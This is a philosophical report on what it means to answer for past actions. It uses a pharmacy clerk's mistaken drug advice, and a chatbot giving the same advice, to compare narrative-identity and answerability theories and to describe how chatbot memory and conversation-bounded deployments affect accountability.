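# Answering for one's past actions: life stories, apology, amends and promises in people and in AI systems

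## What it is to answer for something one did

To answer for a past action is to respond to someone who asks what one did and why. People do this constantly, whether over a broken cup or in a criminal court. Some philosophers start from moral responsibility and ask when it is fair to demand a person's reasons, while others start from personal identity and ask what makes a past action part of someone's life. Chatbots that give advice also raise the practical question of whether anyone or anything can answer for advice from a program that has no memory of giving it.

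Suppose a customer at a pharmacy asks the clerk on Monday whether he can take two medicines together, and she tells him he can. By Wednesday he is ill because the two interact badly. On Friday he comes back and asks her why she said he could.

His question is short, but he may be after several things:

- The facts: what exactly she told him, and about which two medicines.
- Her reasons. Perhaps she looked up both names and the database was out of date. Perhaps she misread one of them, or there was a queue and she guessed.
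- An admission that she said it and that it was wrong. He may already know both, and still want to hear it from her.
- An apology.
- Repair, such as the cost of the doctor's visit or help in finding a safe replacement.
- A promise that she will check properly next time.

In practice, one of these can happen without the others. The clerk may disclose every fact without admitting fault, as people do on legal advice. She may apologise at length without knowing why she said what she said. The pharmacy's insurer can pay the doctor's bill without anyone explaining why they acted as they did.

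From here on, an account is what a person says when asked what she did and why, including any justification or excuse. The clerk gives a justification if she claims that her advice was right in the circumstances (his doctor knew of the interaction and wanted him on both drugs anyway). She gives an excuse if she concedes that the advice was wrong but offers a reason not to hold it against her (the database was faulty). Some philosophers define an account differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out Michael McKenna's view, which treats the exchange as a conversation in stages: a "moral contribution" (her advice), a "moral address" (his complaint) and a "moral account" (her response). For McKenna, an apology can be the account. It is better to keep accounts and apologies separate, since a speaker might manage one and fail at the other.

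### Causing it, answering for it, paying for it

Causing a harm is different from being answerable for it. The clerk's advice helped cause the illness, but so did the warehouse that shipped the pills and the bus that took the customer home, and a bus has no reasons to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but whether he is to blame is still an open question. A person can also be answerable without having caused any harm. If the customer had thrown the pills away, the clerk would have caused no illness, but he could still have come back on Friday to ask why she had given him that advice.

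Answering also differs from being punished. The clerk might give such a good answer that the customer drops the matter, or the pharmacy might dismiss her without asking her anything. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, builds a theory on this difference in *Answering for Crime* (Duff, 2007), treating responsibility as being answerable to those with the standing to call one to account, and liability as a further matter. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009), he uses the distinction to explain why criminal law separates offences from defences. Roughly, proof of the offence gives the accused something to answer for, and a defence is an answer good enough to avert conviction. A rule can therefore be strict in two ways. It can hold people liable whatever their answer is, or it can make them answer even where they may turn out to be blameless.

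Duff's point about standing also applies to the pharmacy. The customer is clearly entitled to ask the clerk for an explanation, but a stranger in the queue who overhears the conversation may not be, even if the clerk has a lot to explain.

### The vocabulary

When the customer walks in on Friday, he assumes that the woman behind the counter is the one who spoke to him on Monday. Marya Schechtman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* summarises, calls whether this is the same individual a "reidentification" question. She separates it from the "characterization" question of what makes an action, an experience or a trait properly someone's own. Narrative identity, an answer to the characterization question, is the identity a person has as the subject of one life story, as distinct from being the same body or the same stream of memories. On this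 view, Monday's advice belongs to the clerk because it has a place in the story she could correctly tell about herself, in which she took the job, worked the Monday shift and was in a hurry. Critics reply that a correct story can only report a unity that was already there. Alasdair MacIntyre went further than Schechtman's question requires and held that being the subject of a life story in itself makes a person accountable to others for what she does in it.

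This report uses three terms from the philosophy of responsibility. Attributability means that an act or attitude reflects on the person whose it is, as a careless reply may reflect on the clerk. Answerability means that others can properly ask a person for the reasons behind an act or attitude. Liability to blame means that others may resent a person, sanction her or require her to repair the harm. David Shoemaker (2011) draws these distinctions in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. Philosophers dispute whether they mark three kinds of responsibility or one, and Smith (2012) argues for one in a reply with the same main title. If Shoemaker is right, an agent, possibly including a chatbot, can be responsible in one sense but not another. A review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses this consequence for agents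 in general.

Different authors use "accountable" to mean different things. For MacIntyre, as *A Criticism of Alasdair MacIntyre’s Account of Narrative Identity* (Abedi Renani, Hasanzadeh and Sarparast Sadat, 2022) explains, people are accountable to the others who figure in their stories. Others can ask the clerk for an account, and she is entitled to ask them for theirs. Shoemaker uses "accountability" in a harsher sense. In the passage that Smith quotes, to hold someone to account is "precisely to sanction that person", and a sanction may be anything from expressed anger to physical harm. Gary Watson, who wrote before Shoemaker, also connects the word with demands and adverse treatment. From here on, "accountable" has only MacIntyre's meaning, and "liability to blame" means what Shoemaker calls accountability.

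### What a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates what should come next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its responses depend on its weights, which are numbers the developer sets during training. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so nothing the customer types on Monday changes them. Every conversation with that model uses the same weights.

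The model itself keeps nothing between one reply and the next. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes how the software sends the model the entire conversation so far for each new reply, and the model works from that text. This is roughly like a letter-writer who rereads the whole correspondence before adding each line and forgets all of it afterwards. A model can process only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, so the earliest part of a long enough conversation drops out.

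Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a reply depends on the weights, the text and a sampling procedure, which chooses partly at random among likely continuations. This matters for the pharmacy because it means an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question on different days.

An instance is one run of a model in one conversation. A popular model has many instances running at once, all on the same weights but each with its own text. The persona is the character, with a name and a manner, that the model presents across these conversations. Someone who complains that "Claude told me so" probably means the persona, though it is hard to say whether the persona, the instance or the model told them.

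Developers can also add external memory, meaning stored notes or transcripts that software places in the context window of a later conversation. Natangelo insists that this is retrieval, not retention, because the notes are added as text and the model itself doesn't change. He illustrates the weakness with an invented case similar to the pharmacy one. A user's stored notes record favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The user reports painful urination, and the chatbot suggests aspirin. The user objects, citing the condition, and the chatbot suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries a similar warning. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen, but it illustrates how a system could have a fact on file and still fail to act on it.

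A system with no such memory is conversation-bounded, meaning it carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies a record from outside. Some chatbots in late 2026 do have such memory. ChatGPT has had some form of it since April 2024. At first it stored what users told it to store. From 2025 it drew on past chats automatically, and according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it now writes and updates a prose profile of each user. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Claude's memory reached free accounts in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists it as on by default for individual plans.

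These memories have gaps, some accidental and some deliberate. In OpenAI's own tests, as reported by The Decoder, the rate of successful factual recall was 41.5 percent in 2024, 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent for the new system, which still fails about one time in six. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* tells users not to expect ChatGPT to remember every detail of past chats. By default, Claude does not save health topics, so it might not remember a question about two medicines. On Claude's business plans, memory is off until the organisation's owner turns it on, and Anthropic does not offer it to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

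A less obvious gap is that the notes are about the user and may leave out what the chatbot said. The memory Anthropic describes covers the user's work, projects, preferences and acquaintances. A chatbot could start Friday's conversation with a note that the customer works nights and likes short answers, but nothing about what it told him on Monday. Claude has a separate feature on paid plans that searches old chats and can retrieve passages from the earlier conversation.

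Users can also turn all of this off. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat does not appear in the history and cannot be reopened from there unless the user saves it. However, Zahn (2026) reported in August, in the Notebookcheck news item *ChatGPT*, that temporary chats can now draw on saved memories, so a chat may use old notes even though it leaves none behind. The same model can therefore be conversation-bounded for one customer and not for another, depending on the product, the contract and the user's settings. Because boundedness is a property of the deployment, claims about what "AI" can or cannot remember are usually claims about one of these arrangements.

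### The pharmacy case with a chatbot

Suppose the customer instead asks a conversation-bounded chatbot his question on Monday. It tells him he can take the two medicines together, and he falls ill as before. On Friday he asks why it said that, which he could do in three ways.

(a) He reopens Monday's conversation and types his question below the advice. The software sends the whole exchange to the model, so the context window contains the advice and whatever reasons the chatbot wrote at the time.

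(b) He starts a new conversation, with no record of the old one. The model's weights are the same, so if he asks again about the two medicines, it may repeat the bad advice, or sampling may produce a better answer. In neither case would it be remembering Monday's conversation. If the chatbot apologizes for what it told him then, it is relying entirely on his account of what happened.

(c) He starts a new conversation and pastes in Monday's transcript. The context window contains the same words as in (a), but this time he put them there, and the model may have no way to check whether he changed them.

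To the customer, (a) feels like going back to the same clerk and (c) like explaining himself to a new one, but the model works in much the same way in both. It has kept nothing since Monday, so on Friday it works from Monday's text, which the software supplies in (a) and the customer supplies in (c). If that is the only difference, it is hard to see why the chatbot should have more to answer for in (a). One could conclude that it is fully answerable in both cases, or that reopening the old conversation only makes it look answerable.

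In one variation of the case, the clerk has forgotten Monday entirely and has to read what she said in the pharmacy's log. In another, she is off on Friday and a colleague reads the same log. Both women have the same information. The colleague can state the facts and may be able to arrange a refund, but she can only guess at the reasons, and it would be bizarre for her to say "I was in a hurry". The forgetful clerk may also be guessing, but she is still the right person to ask. Smith holds that it can make sense to demand someone's reasons even if she no longer remembers them, as long as there were reasons and it is reasonable to expect her to defend them.

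The chatbot in (c) might be like the forgetful clerk, in which case it can read the transcript and answer for the advice as its own. Or it might be like the colleague, who can report Monday's advice and perhaps help, while someone else has to answer for it. A better memory feature would not settle which, because the colleague could know the log by heart and Monday's advice would still not be hers. We need to work out which of the things the customer came for, from the facts to the promise, require a subject who was there on Monday and will still be there next week, and which require only an accurate record and someone willing to read it.

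## Why being the subject of a life story makes one accountable

On MacIntyre's account in *After Virtue* (1981), the forgetful clerk can be questioned about Monday's advice because she is the subject of the life in which she gave it, whether or not she remembers doing so. This is a reason to take the advice up with her and not with her colleague.

MacIntyre makes the argument in chapter 15 of a book about the virtues. He asks whether we can sensibly judge a human life as a whole, as we seem to do when we call someone honest and mean more than that she is honest at work. He thinks modern habits make this harder, because people separate work from leisure and private life from public life, and philosophers break conduct up into single actions. So he starts with single actions and tries to show that they cannot be understood on their own.

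### The man digging his garden

Someone asks what a man digging in his garden is doing. MacIntyre lists five answers that could all be true: digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter, or pleasing his wife. Some of these may describe what the man intends, and others only the results of what he does, whether or not he is aware of them. To know what he is doing, we need to know which intention is primary, and that depends on what he would do if his beliefs changed. Suppose he would stop if he learned that his wife no longer cared about the garden, but would continue if he stopped believing that digging was good for him. Then he is digging to please her, and the exercise is incidental.

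Each answer also places the digging in a different history. "Preparing for winter" places it in the yearly round of a household with a garden, and "pleasing his wife" places it in the history of a marriage. MacIntyre calls these settings. Someone who knew nothing of winters or marriages could watch the man dig without learning what he was doing. One intention can also be part of another. A man at a desk may be writing a sentence, finishing his book, joining a debate and trying to get tenure, and we understand the shorter projects through the longer ones.

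MacIntyre argues that an action needs a story as well as a purpose to make sense. He imagines a stranger at a bus stop who turns to him and announces the Latin name of the common wild duck. The sentence is clear, but we don't know what the man is doing by saying it. He might have mistaken MacIntyre for someone who asked him about ducks in the library yesterday, his therapist might have told him to practise talking to strangers, or he might be a spy giving a code phrase. Any of these stories would explain what he did. But if he says that he was answering a question, and agrees that nobody had asked him one, he has named a purpose and we still don't understand him.

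Similarly, the clerk's "yes" on Monday may have been a considered answer or a way to shorten the queue, and the words in the log would be the same either way.

### From intelligible action to accountability

We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A stretch of behaviour counts as a particular action only under the agent's intentions and beliefs.
2. Those intentions make sense only in a history, which includes the agent's longer projects and the settings in which he acts.
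3. To say what someone did is therefore to tell part of a history.
4. Such a history has a subject, a single character whose intentions these were and who persists through it.
5. To be that subject is to be open to requests for an account of what one did, underwent or witnessed at any earlier point, and to be entitled to make such requests of others.

The garden and bus stop examples give good support for the first three steps. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, which is to show why having a history should mean having to answer for it.

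For MacIntyre, to see something as an action is to see it as flowing intelligibly from someone's intentions, motives and purposes, and so as something we can appropriately ask that person to explain. We can ask a man why he dug up the roses, and his intentions supply the answer, but it makes no sense to ask a spade why it fell off the wall. MacIntyre thinks the most basic distinction here is that we can hold human beings, but not other beings, to account for what they author. He asserts this without arguing for it at length, so his claim doesn't by itself settle whether chatbots can be held to account.

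People are entitled to ask others to account for themselves because their lives overlap. The clerk and the customer are minor characters in each other's stories. Each can say what he or she did, ask what the other did, and puzzle over where the two accounts disagree. These exchanges are themselves events in both lives, so they help to make the stories they are about. If the clerk explains herself on Friday, Monday's advice may become a mistake that the two of them sorted out. If she refuses to discuss it, the same advice may become the start of a lawsuit.

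Still, MacIntyre claims more than he has shown when he says that it is *always* appropriate to ask an agent for an account. His argument shows that the question makes sense when someone asks the clerk, but not that the stranger in the queue may insist on a reply. Duff's point about standing suggests that the stranger may not.

### Why the three ideas come together

MacIntyre's account seems circular. We ask the clerk about Monday because she is the person who gave the advice, but he explains being the same person partly by what we can ask her. He accepts this circularity, saying that identity, intelligibility and accountability presuppose one another and that none is more fundamental than the others.

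Without identity, there would be nobody on Friday to ask about Monday. Without intelligibility, the clerk would have nothing to explain, since on Monday she would only have made a sound. Without accountability, most stories would no longer make sense, because so much of what happens between people consists of asking for explanations and giving or refusing them. MacIntyre illustrates identity with the hero of *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Saying that the Count is the same person as the prisoner of the Château d'If means that it makes sense to ask him how he came to be both.

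This puts MacIntyre at odds with John Locke, who made personal identity depend on consciousness of the past, and with Locke's successors, who look for it in chains of psychological connection. Such connections come in degrees, since a man of fifty has kept some of the memories and opinions he had at forty and lost others. But other people do not hold him any less accountable for his past because of this. "I am forever whatever I have been at any time for others," MacIntyre writes, and anyone may call on a person to answer for it, however much that person has changed. He adds that a person may have forgotten, suffered brain damage, or not been paying attention at the time. She may then have no account to give, but it still makes sense to ask her and not somebody else.

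That fits the forgetful clerk well, but it helps much less when identity and accountability are both in doubt. The customer who pastes Monday's transcript into a new conversation wants to know whether the chatbot now replying to him is the one that gave the advice. MacIntyre's test is whether it makes sense to ask the chatbot how it came to say what it said on Monday. But someone who doubts that it is the same chatbot will doubt, for the same reason, that this question makes sense. If each of these concepts depends on the others, we can't use one to establish another.

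### Living a story and being able to tell one

We can read MacIntyre's conclusion in two ways. On the weak reading, an accountable person must be able to place an act in a story when someone asks. The clerk meets this condition if she can explain on Friday that she had just come on shift, that the queue was out of the door and that she confused one drug with another, even if she hasn't thought about it since Monday. On the strong reading, she must already live her life as a unified story, understanding each episode as part of a whole that runs from birth to death.

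MacIntyre often sounds as if he holds the strong view. He calls the human being a story-telling animal, describes the unity of a life as the unity of a quest for the good, and insists that people live stories before anyone tells them. The philosopher Louis Mink had denied this, arguing that life has no beginnings, middles or ends until someone looks back and supplies them. MacIntyre replies by asking whether Mink has never heard of death. Roquentin, the narrator of Sartre's novel *La Nausée*, believes that any story falsifies a life. MacIntyre responds by asking what actions would look like without narrative order. The best example he can find is a page of Samuel Johnson's travel notes from France ("Country towns all beggars"), which reads like disjointed parts of a story that Johnson could have told.

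These are decent replies to Mink and Sartre, but they don't show that explaining an action requires the story of a whole life. To explain what the man in the garden is doing, we need to know about his marriage's past and the coming winter, but not his life from birth to death. For the man at the bus stop, we need only what happened in the library the day before. The examples show that an action needs *some* history, and MacIntyre bases the further claim about a whole life on two other things. One is that people can ask about any earlier point in a person's life, which means that every episode must be open to explanation, but not that a single plot must connect them. The other is his theory of the virtues, which is about what it is to live well. A person can live badly, without direction, and still have to explain why she dug up the roses. The argument therefore supports the weak reading.

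Timing is also a problem. Camp observes in *Stories and Selves* that narrative conceptions make the self the protagonist of a lifelong story, whose events get their meaning from what they contribute to its ending. If we took this strictly, nobody could say what Monday's advice amounted to until the clerk had died. But the customer isn't asking what the advice meant in the clerk's whole life, and he can get a good answer on Friday.

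The weak reading needs correcting. As I have stated it so far, it would exempt the forgetful clerk, who can't place Monday's advice in her life story, and MacIntyre explicitly declines to exempt people like her. He requires only a general ability to explain oneself, which she has even though she can't account for Monday. That ability isn't sufficient, because if it were, the colleague with the log would be answerable for the advice too.

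Galen Strawson denies that everyone lives narratively, and offers himself as a counterexample. *Against Narrativity* (Strawson 2004) distinguishes "Diachronics", who feel that the self they are now was there in the remoter past and will be there in the future, from "Episodics", who have little or no such feeling. Strawson remembers falling out of a boat, but has no sense that this happened to the self now remembering it. He rejects both the claim that people ordinarily experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. If his report of himself is accurate, it counts heavily against the strong reading. It doesn't count against the weak one, because he accepts that he is the same human being who fell out of the boat, that he knows a fair amount about his past and that it has special moral relevance for him now. He could tell the boat's owner what had happened. (He also concedes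 in a footnote that MacIntyre, in the passages he quotes, does not explicitly require a person to see his own life as a narrative.) Strawson could reply that the weak reading is trivial, as he says of the idea that making coffee is a narrative because the steps have to be done in the right order. It probably is trivial as a theory of how people experience their lives. But it was meant to identify who can give an account, and for that purpose it should require only a modest ability that Episodics and Diachronics share.

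### The railway official who did not ask

A person may tell an intelligible and sincere story about what he did and still fail to answer for it. MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a man called J, who grew up in a society of sharply defined roles. He learned that a good person performs his assigned duties and does not trespass on what isn't his concern. He rose to a railway post in which he scheduled trains, monitored their drivers and dealt with breakdowns. Early on he was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly to attend to his job, and he got into the habit of not noticing. He kept the habit later, when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When someone questioned him about it afterwards, he said sincerely that he had not known, that it was not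 for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

J easily satisfies the weak reading, since he can say what he did and why, and show where it fits in his career. MacIntyre still thinks the defence fails, so long as J had the full powers of a moral agent. On the account he sets out, people are responsible for what they do intentionally, for aspects of their actions that they should have been aware of, and for at least some of the effects they could reasonably have predicted.

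Roles do sometimes permit a person to ignore the effects of an action. An examiner is right to give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if that candidate is also the most arrogant and will be more unbearable afterwards. But if a clerk in a lost property office returns a handgun to its owner, as his job requires, knowing that the owner is dangerously paranoid, the job doesn't excuse him. It might not excuse him even if he hadn't known, because he may have been at fault for not finding out. MacIntyre gives no formula for telling such cases apart, but he says that part of what we expect of a moral agent is the ability to do so in practice and to give reasons. Lacking this ability is one reason we don't regard children, or people with some kinds of brain damage, as full moral agents.

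J would reply that his role set the limits of his responsibility. But we can then ask why he took his assigned responsibilities to be the only ones he had. He was taught that the standards of his society were the best there were, and everyone he worked with believed it too. Condemning him therefore means holding him responsible for not questioning what nobody around him questioned, which is asking a lot. MacIntyre recognises this and asks whether some social orders might prevent people from understanding themselves as moral agents at all. People gain justified confidence in their own judgement partly by exposing it to criticism from co-workers, family and friends, but J's superiors had trained him to stop asking questions.

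The paper is also more specific about who is owed an account, which *After Virtue* left vague. Anyone who fails in a role owes one to particular people. As moral agents, people owe accounts to at least two further groups: those with whom they have deliberated, and those whose settled standards they challenge. Oddly, the passengers on J's trains belong to neither group, although they would seem to have the strongest claim, but the words "at least" leave room for them.

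We question J even though he kept his work separate from the rest of his life. MacIntyre says that moral agents need integrity, which means being the same kind of person in different settings, and constancy, which means pursuing the same goods over a long time. This might seem to support the strong reading, but if a unified life were a condition of being accountable, J could plead that he never had one, and anybody could avoid awkward questions by keeping the parts of their life separate. It makes more sense to say that J should have brought the parts of his life together, and that his failure to do so is one of the things he has to explain.

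### Schechtman's constraints on the story

Marya Schechtman claims more for the life story than MacIntyre's argument requires. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) she holds that people constitute themselves as persons by having an autobiographical narrative. Strawson quotes a passage that seems to require each individual to conceive of his life as a conventional, linear story, though he notes that she has weaker versions of the view. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview in the Finnish philosophical magazine *niin & näin*, she explains that the narrative is mostly unspoken. When she sits down to answer the interviewer's questions, she brings an understanding of herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career who has agreed to do this, and it affects what she writes. She puts parts of the story into words when other people need to understand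 her.

*Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) describes two constraints that Schechtman places on a person's life story. The *articulation constraint* requires that she be able to explain, at least locally, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. The *reality constraint* requires that her story cohere with the facts, and rules out gross errors and delusions that she will not revise in the face of evidence.

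Schechtman illustrates articulation with a man who doesn't know he is hostile to his brother, and so can't explain the hostility that others see in his behavior. She concludes that the hostility is part of his story but less fully his than the parts he can put into words. Mackenzie and Poltera disagree. They grant that he isn't autonomous with respect to the hostility, since he can't reflect on it, but they think it may be central to who he is. On accountability, they seem to be right. The brother has every reason to ask why he is treated this way, and "I had no idea I was doing it" would only begin to answer him. If conduct were less a person's own whenever he failed to understand it, people would have less to answer for the less they examined themselves.

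The reality constraint is easier to defend, but it too needs care. Mackenzie and Poltera discuss Elyn Saks, a law professor who wrote a memoir of her schizophrenia. When she was ill, Saks believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. She was sincere, and in a sense she was taking responsibility, but there were no killings to answer for, and her friends needed to treat what she said as a symptom rather than a confession. A true account of her life would therefore leave out the killings but include the fact that she has such delusions. A rule that excluded everything psychotic would wrongly exclude that fact too, and she could form an accurate picture of herself only once she accepted that her illness was part of it. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects more broadly that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and so shuts many people with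 psychiatric disabilities out of full personhood.

Her later work makes this somewhat less harsh. She told niin & näin that she now distinguishes between the "basic person", whose life is biological, psychological and social from the start, and the "moral self", who needs narrative abilities. Someone with Alzheimer's disease remains fully a person in the basic sense. Moral selfhood comes in degrees, and as it diminishes, we should no longer expect certain things of the person. For example, a carer whose patient accuses her of stealing does not demand that he justify himself.

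The reality constraint also applies to the pharmacy example. Suppose the customer edits Monday's transcript to include advice the chatbot never gave, then pastes it in. If the chatbot apologises for that advice, it is admitting to something that did not happen, however fluent the apology is.

In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman returns to these questions through "Mr Thompson", a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Thompson had Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder that destroys the ability to form new memories. In Sacks's case history, Thompson, a former grocer, mistook his doctor for a customer and then for one old acquaintance after another, and had a story ready each time. While discussing Thompson, Sacks suggested that each of us lives a narrative and that "this narrative is us". Schechtman finds the popularity of this idea puzzling at first sight, given how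 unreliable people's stories about themselves are. She agrees that any correct account of the self must allow for self-deception.

Her solution is to separate two claims. The first is that a person must have a self-narrative to be a moral agent at all, and the second is that the narrative's content determines the person's real moral character. Someone can accept that agents need a story without accepting that they are whoever they say they are. Thompson shows why accountability needs this separation. If someone had asked him what he had done that morning, he would presumably have given an answer, and a different one ten minutes later. He could produce a story on request, but the facts of the morning did not constrain it. This further limits the weak reading, because the ability to place an act in a story has to include some ability to get the story right, or to accept correction when someone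 else has the facts.

### What nobody can tell

Judith Butler, in *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005), argues that a person can't fully narrate the conditions that formed her, however honest she is. The people who raised her shaped what she wants and fears before she could speak, and she can't remember it happening. She explains herself in terms she did not invent, under social norms that already determine which explanations are respectable. She also always gives her account to somebody, and her relation to that person affects what she says in ways she can't fully report.

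MacIntyre would accept much of this. He says that people enter a story that others began, and are never more than co-authors of their own lives. But Butler's argument counts against the strong reading, since a person can hardly be required to have a complete and unified story if nobody has ever had one.

Butler does not think that the gaps in our accounts of ourselves weaken accountability. On Butler's view, they come from our dependence on one another, which is itself a source of responsibility. Butler objects instead to the demand for perfect coherence, and regards it as a kind of violence when people press it on each other. This seems right for most of what we ask in practice. The customer wants to know why the clerk said yes. She can tell him that she hurried, though she may not know how she became someone who hurries when people are waiting. If he went on to ask about her childhood,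 he would be asking for an explanation he doesn't need and she can't give.

The harder cases are those in which the explanation is missing. A man may treat foreigners with contempt he absorbed before he was five, and when someone asks for his reasons, he may have none beyond the contempt itself. Butler's argument could give us reason to judge him less harshly. But we can still properly ask him for his reasons, because he can consider whether the contempt is justified without knowing where it came from.

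For the same reason, a chatbot's inability to recount the training that fixed its weights doesn't show that it can't give an account of anything it says. By that standard, the clerk couldn't either. Any difference between them has to lie in what each can say about Monday's advice.

J could have told his questioners that he once wondered what was in the wagons, and why he stopped wondering, but he could not have told them how his schooling had made the railway's rules seem beyond question.

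## Answerability as being open to a demand for reasons

J, the railway official, could tell a coherent story about his career, but more of it would not have satisfied his questioners, who wanted to know whether he thought his assigned duties were a good enough reason not to find out what the trains carried. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and those who follow him, being responsible for something means being open to this kind of question, which is about a person's judgement about reasons rather than the course of her life.

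### From judgement to responsibility

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon calls attitudes "judgment-sensitive" if they normally depend on a person's judgement about reasons. Beliefs, fears, resentments and intentions are examples. If the clerk believes that two medicines are safe together and then reads a reliable warning that they aren't, she will normally stop believing it, and if she didn't, her thinking would have gone wrong. Hunger isn't judgment-sensitive, because someone who has just eaten a large lunch may see no reason to be hungry and still be hungry.

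Angela Smith builds a theory of responsibility on this idea in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2008). She starts from the claim that much of what people do and feel reflects their judgements about what reasons they have, even when those judgements are hasty or mistaken. When an act or attitude reflects a person's judgement, it makes sense to ask her to defend it, and to admit fault if she can't. The same demand makes no sense for something like height, which doesn't reflect a judgement. If someone asks Smith why she is so short, she might mention her genes, but she can't justify her height. She concludes that being morally responsible for something means that it reflects one's judgement in a way that makes it reasonable to be asked to defend it.

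The definition does not require choice. Few people choose their beliefs or resentments, but others can still ask for the reasons behind them. Smith therefore disagrees with "volitionalists", who think that people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen. People can also be responsible without having done anything wrong. The clerk is as answerable for good advice as for bad.

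The philosopher Susan Wolf objects that theories of this type give us only a superficial kind of responsibility. Earthquakes and defective tyres also have bad qualities that show in what they do, so if blaming someone amounts to saying that her conduct reveals a bad quality, we could blame a tyre. Smith replies with the example of a hearing test she once failed at school. The doctor found that she fell below a standard, but he had no grounds for reproaching her, and it would have made no sense to ask her to defend her hearing. Moral criticism differs from this sort of grading because the critic implicitly demands that the person justify herself, and nobody makes that demand of a tyre.

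### Forgetting and failing to notice

People don't choose to forget birthdays, but Trakas points out in *Mnemonic agency?* that they blame each other for forgetting their mothers' birthdays, as if they could have acted differently. This is awkward for a volitionalist, who ties responsibility to choice and so has to look for some earlier choice, such as not writing the date down. Smith, who uses the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), has a simpler explanation. What people notice, what they overlook and what occurs to them generally reflect what they take to be important. The mother is hurt because the lapse seems to show how much she matters to her son, whether or not he could have made himself remember. Smith's explanation fits another of Trakas's examples even better, in which someone deciding on a promotion forgets the default male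 candidate's mistakes and the achievements of women and minority colleagues.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. A man whose wife is in intensive care may forget his mother's birthday while caring about his mother as much as ever. His lapse reflects no judgement about her, so on Smith's view he has nothing to justify. To tell whether someone is answerable for forgetting, we have to know why he forgot, and often he doesn't know himself.

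Suppose the clerk failed to notice on Monday that the customer's second medicine interacts with the first. She may have glanced at only the first few letters of its name because people were waiting. Her inattention then reflects a judgement that serving them quickly mattered more than reading the whole label, even if she never put this into words. Or she may have read both labels with ordinary care and momentarily mistaken one name for another. It is hard to find a judgement about what matters in a lapse like that. But in both cases she told the customer that he could take the two together, which expressed a belief, and he can ask what she based it on. She is therefore answerable for the advice either way, but perhaps not for a momentary lapse that led to it.

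### Shoemaker's objection

Shoemaker argues that Scanlon and his followers conflate attributability with answerability and neglect liability to blame. His first example, as Smith reports it, is a man who fears spiders while sincerely believing that they aren't dangerous. We could ask him to justify the fear or the belief. But we also criticise him for being irrational, and he surely has no judgement in favour of holding two conflicting attitudes. He seems responsible for his irrationality without being able to answer for it.

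Shoemaker also describes the mother of a serial killer, who judges her son worthless but can't stop caring about him, and a woman who still cares about a former partner who treated her horribly. He thinks these attachments never rested on reasons, so reasons don't remove them. Asking the women to justify them would be pointless, because they have no justification to give. Yet the attachments reveal a lot about who the women are. Shoemaker says that when we call someone cruel, generous or a hopeless romantic, we are often judging her by commitments of this sort, and so treating her as responsible for them. If he is right, some attitudes are attributable to people even though they can't answer for them.

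Shoemaker tells two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from liability to blame. In *Anniversary*, Martha hints every year at the present she would like, but George misses the hints and brings her carnations, her least favourite flower. She gives up hinting, quietly disappointed. In *Cheating*, she finds proof that George has had several affairs, and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George responsible in a different sense in each story. George fell short of what she hoped for from the marriage when he brought carnations, but his affairs broke one of its basic demands and exposed him to sanctions.

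Smith responds by comparing irrationality to racism. Once we know that a woman is answerable for her contempt for nonwhites and for refusing to hire Black applicants, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also answerable for her racism, because her racism consists entirely of such attitudes. Similarly, the man is answerable for his fear and his belief. When we call him irrational, we are telling him to reconsider them, since they can't both be right.

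Smith doubts that the mother's love has no reasons behind it. A woman who gave her son up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel it. The killer's mother may still take the years they spent together as a reason to care, although she judges that his crimes outweigh it. People often treat something as a reason without endorsing it. A manager with sincerely egalitarian beliefs may find herself distrusting an applicant because of his race, and it makes sense to ask her to justify this, even though she has no good answer and would be ashamed of the one she has. Smith admits that she can't prove that every such attachment contains a judgement. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people often make up justifications after a quick moral intuition. Smith replies that the intuition may itself contain a judgement, and that no experiment has yet settled whether it does.

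Smith's stronger objection is that Shoemaker would make people responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a good deal of how a person treats others, and other people plan around it, but they don't hold the person responsible for it. Smith imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for never visiting a badly injured friend in hospital, then takes it back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The speaker seems to have assumed that Joe could answer for staying away, which suggests that even a judgement of character depends on answerability.

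Smith changes the ending of the carnation story so that one year Martha finally loses her temper and asks George why he bothers. He has done nothing different, so her outburst can hardly have changed the kind of responsibility he has. Smith concludes that he is answerable in both stories, and that Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are much worse.

### Having nothing to say

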